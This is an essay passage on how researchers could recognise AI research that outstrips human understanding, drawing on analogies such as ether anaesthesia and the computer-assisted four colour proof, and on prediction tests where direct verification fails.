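All five criteria assume that somebody can recognise a success. Chan and colleagues warn that automated AI research could produce errors that people struggle to notice and results that people struggle to understand, perhaps because the results use new mathematics.

A field can recognise some advances without understanding them. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s because patients plainly felt no pain, though they did not know how it worked. Mathematicians accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem in much the same way. In both cases, people understood the question and could confirm the answer, but lacked an explanation for it.

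If the question is new as well, it is much harder to recognise that an AI has surpassed researchers. Suppose an AI proposes a concept that reorganises much of economics, but no economist can follow it, and there is no agreed statement for a proof checker to test. The AI could still use the concept to make predictions that economists understand, such as how a tax will affect employment in ten cities. If its predictions were repeatedly better than theirs, they would have good reason to think it drew on something they had missed, though not that the concept made its predictions better. They could also teach the concept to students as a set of rules and see whether those students solved ordinary problems better than others.

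Philosophy and long-range strategy may offer no such test for decades. Experts in these fields could not tell a profound idea from fluent nonsense, and asking another AI system would help only if they had independent reason to trust its judgement. They would have to wait until someone found a way to explain the idea, as mathematicians did for the Jacobian map after four days. If an explanation took much longer, an AI could be better than every researcher in the field without any of them being able to tell.
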